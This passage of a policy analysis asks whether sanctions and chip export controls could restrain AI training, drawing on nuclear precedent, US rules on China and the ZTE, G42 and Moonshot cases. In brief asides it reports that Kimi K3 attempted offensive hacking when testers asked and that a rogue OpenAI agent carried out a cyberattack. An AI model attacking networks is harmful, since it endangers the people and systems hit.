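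He treats this as evidence that civil programmes help outsiders detect weapons work in time. But the assessments overestimated progress 48% of the time for countries with civil programmes, compared with 15% for the others, and were correct 37% and 33% of the time, respectively. Intelligence agencies seem to have been more suspicious of countries with civil programmes without being much more accurate about them. A suspicious state that threatens sanctions misses fewer violations, but it is also more likely to punish a target that has complied.

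Governments can also watch for the wrong route to a bomb. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work.

### Was it really the sanctions?

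Two other changes in the 1970s could help explain why fewer states started nuclear programmes. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the middle of the decade. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also doubts that export controls explain the decline, because they applied to everyone, while the decline was specifically among states aligned with the United States. Both replies are reasonable, although a treaty may take years to have its full effect.

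American protection is harder to rule out as an explanation. The United States promised to defend many of the states that depended on it, and a state that trusts such a promise has less need for a bomb. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, who both reassure an ally and give Washington something to withdraw, so a link between troops and restraint could come from either the reassurance or the threat of withdrawal. South Korea and Taiwan did start programmes while under American protection, but in the early 1970s both had reason to doubt it, as the United States was reducing its forces in Asia and improving relations with China. Bell (2023) lists protection, arms sales, sanctions and civil nuclear cooperation among the tools of American nonproliferation policy, and Washington often used several at once.

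States' desire for nuclear weapons also rises and falls for reasons other than sanctions. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) warns that the war may increase that desire by suggesting that only nuclear weapons guarantee a country's security. If war can increase it, calmer conditions may account for some of the earlier decline.

The historian Jayita Sarkar argues in the roundtable that Washington made too many exceptions for its policy to be called universal. It waived penalties for both India and Pakistan. Few recent cases test how it would treat a friendly state. Highsmith (2023) notes that Washington's experience in recent decades comes mostly from Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and cites the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan as the last case unlike those three.

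In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the think tank CNAS, Miller also argued that the United States had weakened its sanctions threats by continuing to punish adversaries that had limited their programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped to overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal. Decades earlier, South Africa's leaders thought that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions against them, because those sanctions were also a response to apartheid. Miller does not measure how much these cases have weakened later threats, which would be difficult, but his reasoning is sound.

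### How AI training differs

Taiwan's nuclear power stations would have stopped within a few years without new fuel. AI chips keep working for years after delivery, so cutting off a developer's supply harms its next data centre more than its current training run. Rented computing is more like reactor fuel, because the owner can switch it off during a run. Threats to cut off supply should therefore be more effective against a developer that rents abroad, as Moonshot does, than against one that owns its chips.

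The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of reactor fuel, which gives whoever controls it more leverage. But few foreign governments could use that leverage against the leading American developers. Taiwan, whose factories make most of their chips, could do so, but it depends on the United States for its defence. Targets can also prepare for a cutoff. France chose a reactor design that produced plutonium without foreign supplies, and a country that expects to lose access to chips has a strong reason to make its own.

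Large data centres are about as hard to hide as reactors, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips inside are doing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets inspectors into nuclear sites, but no international body has a similar right to inspect training runs. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that this access is the treaty's main value, since inspections exposed North Korea's violations and left it to other countries to respond. The NPT also gives sanctions some legitimacy. According to RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025), many NPT members accept sanctions as a proper tool against violators, while fewer support military action. Governments that threatened an AI developer would be enforcing a rule that most countries have never agreed to.

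The biggest difference may be that Taiwan could give up reprocessing and still have its electricity. A small civil programme had no economic need for reprocessing, so agreeing to stop did little economic harm and refusing looked suspicious. AI has no equally clear line between civilian and dangerous uses. The same chips and methods produce both harmless and dangerous models, and a skill such as finding software flaws is both valuable and dangerous. A sender could try to draw a line by letting developers keep selling their current models and train new ones below a compute threshold. Developers would accept that more readily than a general order to slow down, but they would still be giving up the product they expected to earn the most from.

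Commercial value also affects which side companies lobby for. Nuclear weapons bring in no revenue, and a country with a large nuclear power industry has powerful companies that would suffer if it sought them. After North Korea's test in 2006, Japanese nuclear officials opposed even considering a bomb because it might harm their plans to reprocess fuel. In AI, the companies that would lose foreign trade are often the ones that want to do the training. But a company is not trying to deter an invasion, so it may back down over a financial loss that a government afraid of one would accept.

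The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons while telling others not to build any, so a state can deny others a technology without giving it up itself. But Taiwan was not competing with the United States for nuclear supremacy, so giving up its programme did not put it further behind. A Chinese AI developer that paused while American ones continued would fall behind them, and it could easily see the threat of sanctions as an American attempt to win. The Soviet Union also helped by opposing the spread of nuclear weapons and using fuel supplies to control its allies' programmes, so states under American pressure could not count on it to rescue them. But China has promised to defend its AI companies against American sanctions.

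Most of these differences make a threat against AI training weaker than the nuclear threat was. The concentrated supply of chips, the ease of switching off rented computing and the financial motives of private companies strengthen it. These three factors matter most when the developer depends on the government making the threat or on other governments that will join it.

### Threatening before the start

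The nuclear record suggests that threatened sanctions work better before a programme has begun, which fits the usual view that deterrence is easier than compellence. But comparing deterred states with defiant ones exaggerates the benefit of acting early. Syria started its programme more than 20 years after the American sanctions laws were passed, so it had plenty of warning. It probably depended too little on the United States for the threat to deter it.

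The leading AI companies have been training larger and larger models for years, so it is too late for a threat to deter them from entering the field. But they made those investments when no government was threatening to punish a training run. In this respect they resemble Taiwan in 1976 more than Syria in 2000, because they have not weighed a penalty and decided to go ahead anyway. If Miller is right, a credible new threat could still change the plans of companies that depend on the country making it.

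The advantage of surprise would not last, because developers that ordered chips after such a law passed would know the penalty, and those that went ahead would tend to be the ones that feared it least. A government that plans to punish training above some compute threshold would therefore do best to announce this while developers are still deciding whether to build data centres capable of such training.

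## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI developers have relied on American-designed chips. Since October 2022, the United States has exploited this dependence by restricting which chips its companies may sell to China. The controls are the best available evidence of what happens to AI training when a government withholds chips, the main input, although the US government did not single out any training run as dangerous.

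### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 to China without a licence. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and the newer H100 but exchanged data more slowly.

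In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on computing power, which ruled out both of these chips. It also stopped Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips through their foreign affiliates. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the computing power of its contemporary, the H200, but a lot of fast memory. This made it weak for training but good for inference, which means running a finished model. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Together, those chips had only as much computing power as about 224,000 H100s.

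The December 2024 rules targeted China's own chip industry. They covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools. BIS also added 140 parties to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Since then, American policy has both tightened and loosened. Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, and since January 2026 it has considered licences for the more powerful H200 case by case.

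### How the remote-access rule works

The earlier rules mostly left Chinese companies free to rent chips they could not buy. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Highsmith. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

The rule measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other listed countries access to advanced chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access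 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This threshold would rule out training on the largest American scale, but a patient developer could stay below it and still train something like a leading Chinese model of 2025. By a rough calculation, 760 rented H100s running at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Moonshot needed about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. The rented chips could do that in a little over five months, though experiments and failed runs would add to the time. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take the same chips more than 50 years.

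The rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that operate as one, so a developer cannot avoid it by dividing its work between them. It also applies to renting through an intermediary and to customers that train models for companies in the listed countries (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

It also applies to chips that data centres bought years ago. An operator in Malaysia needs a licence to start renting to a Chinese company above the threshold (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that already rent to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to get one. Chip suppliers have to ask who owns a data centre's customers. If the operator will not answer and the supplier ships anyway, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

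The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power is a service outside its export rules. It supported a bill to change that, but Congress has not passed it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data-centre operator might therefore have grounds to challenge the rule in court.

### A restriction without a demand

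The remote-access rule applies to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, so training more carefully does not exempt it. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule also does not specify what BIS will consider when it reviews licences.

The published conditions for H200 licences require the seller to show that the export will not reduce chip production for US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The conditions do not cover what the buyer trains or how.

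The remote-access rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is the closest thing to a condition on use. A data centre can provide unlimited computing for these systems if the supplier reports the arrangement, but the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. BIS was evidently willing to write a rule that depends on what the computing is for. It could in principle also exempt companies that keep their training runs below an agreed size, although it would need a way to check them.

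As written, the controls work almost entirely by denying chips to Chinese developers. They include no demand to stop training, so a developer that slows down does so because it has run short of chips, and one that keeps going is not defying the controls.

### The gap with American models

Analysts usually judge the controls by how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index and measures how long the best Chinese models take to match a score an American model has already reached. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4, a model from a leading Chinese AI start-up, was about eight months behind.

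Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. It did much worse in the hacking tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 software flaws to exploit. In the most serious kind of attack, the model runs code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. A developer can therefore match its rivals in a popular commercial skill while trailing far behind in one that worries governments.

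By November the overall gap was about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports a gap of only 2.7% in performance between the two countries' best models (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026)). The two measures are compatible, because a few months of progress may add only a few percent to a test score.

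A fairly steady lag means Chinese models have been improving about as fast as American ones. The controls may have kept Chinese developers from catching up, but they have not steadily widened the gap. The two-year lead that Amodei thought possible in early 2025 has not appeared.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it includes no period without controls. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they would probably be somewhat behind even without the controls.

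### Where China gets its computing power

The controls have a clearer effect on computing power than on models. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a sevenfold difference, while 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about sixteenfold. Money also explains part of the gap, but Chinese companies' willingness to buy smuggled chips suggests that they would have bought more if they could.

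In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted the computing power that Chinese companies had obtained despite the controls, converting every chip into the number of H100s with the same calculating power.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
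| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Estimates of the number of smuggled and rented chips have very wide ranges and vary between researchers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected.

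The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favours tighter controls, more recently estimated that nearly a quarter of China's computing power came from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint. If that is right, more than 40% came from chips that the US had either not yet stopped Chinese companies from renting or failed to keep out of China. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with rented computing power growing faster than the rest (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*).

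ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of all China's computing power but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Their share of training capacity is higher because they tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters. Highsmith's account of Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that Chinese companies can train large models on distant chips, which ChinaTalk had doubted in its earlier article.

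### Delays, and the limits of Chinese chips

Some of the best evidence that the controls can slow training comes from Chinese executives. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both statements are predictions, and executives whose models are late have an obvious reason to blame Washington, though they don't usually like telling investors about delays.

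The forecast of longer gaps between Moonshot's releases is weaker evidence because it came from an unnamed person. But Mint expects Moonshot and other small developers, including DeepSeek, to suffer more than the giants, which have other income and get the best Chinese chips first.

Those chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith cites an IFP comparison that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production. Huawei's newest chip still performs worse than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

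Huawei depends on SMIC, a state-backed chipmaker that has limited capacity and cannot make the most advanced chips. Memory is another bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. Difficulty buying chipmaking machines is a large part of the problem, so restrictions on equipment may have done more lasting damage than restrictions on finished chips.

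Huawei's past output also overstates what China can make alone. Huawei obtained about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that make up a processor, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the controls, according to congressional testimony cited in The Cipher Brief.

### How Chinese companies adapted

Chinese companies responded in part by buying chips before the rules tightened. In the two years or so before October 2022, they bought A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. In the year between the first and second rules, they bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000. Some of that was probably stockpiling, but the year also included the boom that followed ChatGPT, and the two can't be separated using sales figures. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are now believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, which will soften the effect of the November rule.

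The lesson from nuclear weapons that a government should make its threat early is harder to apply to chips, because developers can stockpile them. If the government announces a restriction a year ahead, they have a year to stock up. Advance warning does less to undermine a restriction on rented computing, which developers cannot store, although they could use the time to find another supplier.

Chinese developers also learned to train capable models with less compute. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, while Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147 with roughly 100 times as much training compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute wastefully. Distillation may also explain some of the efficiency of Chinese models, since a developer that trains on another model's outputs has less to discover for itself.

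It is unclear how much of this the controls caused. In written testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) attributed China's focus on efficiency to scarce computing power and capital as well as to Beijing's own priorities. Companies everywhere also try to cut training costs. DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the best-known example, is less informative about the controls than many people assumed, because DeepSeek used H800s, which had been legal to sell to China under the first rule and were barely weaker than the H100 for many purposes.

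James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes increasing amounts of computing power, while the amount needed to match any given level of capability falls over time. If so, efficiency helps a follower stay close to the leader but does not easily let it take the lead. Greater efficiency also weakens any rule based on a compute threshold. For example, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have stopped the training of Grok 4 but not of Kimi K2 Thinking, which was nearly as capable.

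The third response was to switch to Chinese chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's for its next flagship models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

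That forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's bleak view of Huawei. If foreign chips stop arriving, Chinese chips can make up most of the market while developers there remain short of computing power. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, with government spending plans that go back to 2014, eight years before the first rule. But until recently Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training, and the controls have given them a strong reason to make the alternatives work.

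### Was slower training safer?

A developer short of chips has to choose between training a stronger model and testing the one it has. It might well choose to train the stronger model, in which case the controls would slow it down without making it safer. There is little published evidence on how Chinese developers divide their computing power between training and testing, and it does not show that the controls made them less careful.

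Export controls could plausibly make smaller Chinese developers less willing to delay a release for safety tests. Mint notes that these companies lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more. Losing access to chips makes it harder to keep up those releases, and a company might not survive missing one.

There are also signs that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American government testers asked it to. Moonshot also planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so it could not have withdrawn the model later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that some Chinese models released in late 2024 and early 2025 lacked guardrails against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But companies may skimp on safeguards for many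 reasons besides a shortage of chips. A fair test would compare Chinese developers that had plenty of chips with those that did not, and nobody seems to have done this.

Kimi K3 was less dangerous because its developer was behind. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded six and seven times. The lag gave companies some extra time to fix their software before anyone could download a model as skilled as the leading American ones. This safety benefit comes from limiting what the model can do and depends on people using the extra time.

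The controls could also reduce safety by making cooperation harder. The Cairo Review argues that they have blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. It is hard to tell how much progress there would have been without the controls. China still launched a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after the first export-control rule, so the controls had not ended its interest in AI safety.

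### Do the controls work or backfire?

Supporters usually argue that the controls give the United States more time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy, alongside expanding computing power in the United States and its partner countries. On this view, a Chinese success does not prove that the controls have failed, because Chinese developers might have done better with more chips. Jack Clark made this point about DeepSeek in 2025, but he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule will add about six months to the American lead in computing power, if Washington enforces it.

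Critics reply that the controls hurt American and allied chip companies, provoke retaliation and push China to build an industry that Washington can't influence. The Cairo Review puts the cost to the global semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not show how it arrived at the figure. The argument that the controls push China toward self-sufficiency is stronger, since the shift to Chinese chips is already visible.

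Both sides could be right over different periods. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME in January 2025 that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to produce advanced chips, even with huge investment. He expected AI to reach decisive capabilities sooner than that, so he thought a delay was worthwhile even if China eventually became self-sufficient. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the late 2030s has much more reason to worry about losing influence over China's chip supply. Nearly two years later, Huawei's small output supports Allen's view of chipmaking, although he underestimated how well Chinese developers could keep up using the chips they had.

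The November rule should provide a better test than any earlier rule, because it affects computing that Chinese companies already use for their best models. If Washington enforces it and the gap on Epoch AI's index grows well beyond its previous maximum of 14 months, that would be good evidence that denying chips slows training. If the gap stays near seven months, stockpiles, efficiency and distillation probably matter more than supporters of the controls think.

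Even if the controls clearly worked, they would slow only developers that are already behind. American companies, which the controls do not restrict, have led Epoch AI's index throughout. If the most dangerous training runs are those at the frontier, these companies are probably doing them. The controls help with those runs only if American developers use the extra time to be more careful.

If Washington offered chips in return for limits on training, Chinese companies short of computing power would have good reason to be interested, perhaps for years, because Huawei is so far behind. But Beijing may not let the developers accept. When Washington approved H200 sales, Beijing in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers.

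## What happened when governments threatened particular companies?

The US government has bargained with individual companies over access to American technology, but not over how carefully they trained AI models. These cases can show how a company responds when a government singles it out, which general rules on chips cannot. For each case, it helps to know what the government demanded and threatened, what the penalty would have cost, whether outsiders could check compliance, and what the company did. The selection effect distorts this sample too, because companies that give in privately leave little public record.

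### ZTE runs out of parts

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department also drew up a seven-year ban on American companies supplying it, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept its promises, including one to discipline the employees responsible. When officials asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had paid many of those employees their full bonuses.

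The department activated the ban in April 2018. American companies supplied perhaps a quarter of ZTE's components, including the Qualcomm chips in many of its phones, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and spend ten years under the watch of an in-house compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban in July.

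People usually cite ZTE as proof that a supply cut-off works, and it did work, in about two months. But the threat of the suspended ban had already failed for a year before that. ZTE's managers probably didn't expect anyone to check, since they would hardly have risked the whole company over some bonuses. In the earlier formula, the penalty was enormous, but the company's estimate of d, the chance of detection, was close to zero.

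The cut-off hurt quickly because ZTE needed new components every week. A developer that rents its computing would be nearly as exposed. ZTE lost money and managers in the settlement but kept its business, and the compliance team let Washington monitor the company from the inside. The episode alarmed Beijing about its dependence on American chips, so the same ban would probably have less effect on a Chinese company now.

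### G42 picks a side

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 it used equipment from Huawei and held stakes in Chinese technology companies, but it also wanted the best American chips. US officials worried that American technology would leak to China through G42. From October 2023 exporters needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates, which the US government could refuse.

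Much of the pressure was private. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the United States and China and would phase out Chinese hardware. A month later the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, in a deal that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

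Inspectors can look for Huawei equipment in a data centre, so this part of the bargain was fairly easy to check, but the investments were harder. Another Abu Dhabi firm overseen by the same sheikh reportedly took over the fund that had held the Chinese stakes, so G42 may have cut its ties to China more thoroughly than its owners did.

G42 had a lot to gain by complying, which fits Bapat and colleagues' finding that threats work more often alongside a reward. But the reward was computing power, so Washington got a developer to change its suppliers and in return helped it to train larger models. The same bargain would be awkward if the aim were to limit training, since chips given for pausing one run could be used for the next. The government making the threat would have to offer something else, such as customers or investment, or keep control of the chips.

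### Moonshot releases Kimi K3 anyway

The dispute over distillation was already several months old when the US government threatened Moonshot. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

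Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, and the model's abilities caused a sell-off in American technology shares, according to Semafor. Bessent made his general threat against Chinese model makers on 21 July. The next day, US officials accused Moonshot by name of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had built an internal system to distill American models undetected. Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Kratsios also said Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had additional computing power in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations, Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Moonshot did not reply publicly.

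Moonshot had little time to learn from Fable. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so Moonshot could have had access for less than three weeks before unveiling its own model. That is enough time to collect answers for post-training, but not to influence pretraining, which takes months. Moonshot may have used older Claude models for longer.

Bessent said that companies that illegally copied American technology could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List. This implied that Moonshot had to stop distilling without permission. But the reports don't mention a deadline, a demand that it hold back Kimi K3, or anything it could do to have the threat withdrawn. Morgan and Kobayashi's data suggest that vague threats like this one work less often.

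Being put on the Entity List would have ruled out most licences for chips such as the H200. But Chinese developers already struggled to get advanced American chips, and another developer, Zhipu (now known as Z.ai), had survived being listed. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. Zhipu might have done better without the listing, but it went on training models and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year later. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, which the American company Hugging Face used the following month to contain a cyberattack by a rogue OpenAI agent, according to CTV News.

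Financial sanctions could have harmed Moonshot more. It was preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months and hoped to raise money beforehand at a valuation of about $50 billion, and sanctions would have deterred many investors. Moonshot could also have lost American customers. Chinese models account for about 60% of the text that US companies process through OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models.

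On 27 July Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the settings a model acquires in training, as it had promised at the launch (The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). No later penalty could undo the release, but sanctions could still affect Moonshot. The licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could stop American companies from signing one.

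Moonshot had good commercial reasons to go ahead with publishing the model's weights, and a delay would have looked like an admission of guilt. It had stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. Moonshot also described the release as a matter of principle, saying that a broad and open ecosystem was the best environment for such a far-reaching technology (Global Times, *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*).

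Many American companies didn't want tough action either. By 25 July about 50 of them, including OpenAI, Google and AMD, had signed a letter urging Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop. A sanction also harms the country imposing it when that country's own companies use the target's product, and in this case those companies objected before any sanction was imposed.

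### Did the threat change anything?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Moonshot distilled less after July. Only the American developer whose model is being copied sees the traffic, and it sees only some of it because the Chinese companies use commercial proxy services. These services mix distillation with ordinary requests and replace banned accounts within hours. In September Anthropic reported finding 5,380 fake accounts linked to Moonshot. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that in one instance Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own users to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It is unclear how much of this happened after the threat.

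The US government kept accusing Moonshot but did not punish it. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that Moonshot and five other Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American developers to alter their answers to suspicious requests and share intelligence with one another (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

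The Commerce Department added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. On 23 November it listed the Megaspeed companies and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but not Moonshot. The Treasury had apparently not sanctioned Moonshot by early December either. The administration had also held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of government agencies had approved adding them by June, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

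Alibaba called its listing an error and promised to use every legal avenue to fight it. It had some reason for confidence, because in October a federal judge had blocked some of the restrictions it faced for being on a separate Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies (Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). A developer that expects to win in court has less reason to give in, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a training run.

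Before Kimi K3 appeared, Just Security published a proposal for a more orderly threat against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The government would begin with the Entity List. If that did not work, it would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and sanction the individuals involved. Full financial sanctions would follow only if the companies still did not change. At each step the government would say what would reduce the pressure, such as a verifiable commitment to stop distilling and to close the fake accounts. This is much closer to coercion in Schelling's sense than what Bessent said, because the companies would know what came next and how to avoid it. The plan would not solve the problem of checking compliance, and listed Chinese companies have sometimes set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

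### The talks with China survive

In July analysts feared that the threat would damage cooperation on AI safety. The American and Chinese governments were planning talks on AI in September, before a meeting between Trump and Xi. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by CTV News, said that Chinese retaliation could prevent both the talks and the meeting, depending on how many companies Washington targeted and how harshly. Beijing was considering whether to cut off foreign users' access to Chinese models.

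The AI talks between American and Chinese teams went ahead shortly before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive. At the summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent said the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good ways of testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but did not put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

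Threatening a country's AI companies may still harm safety talks with it. Triolo's warning was about penalties, and Washington had imposed none on Moonshot when the leaders met. The talks may have survived because Washington never carried out the threat, perhaps partly to protect the summit. Nothing the two sides agreed to would slow training. Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

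### Washington takes Fable offline

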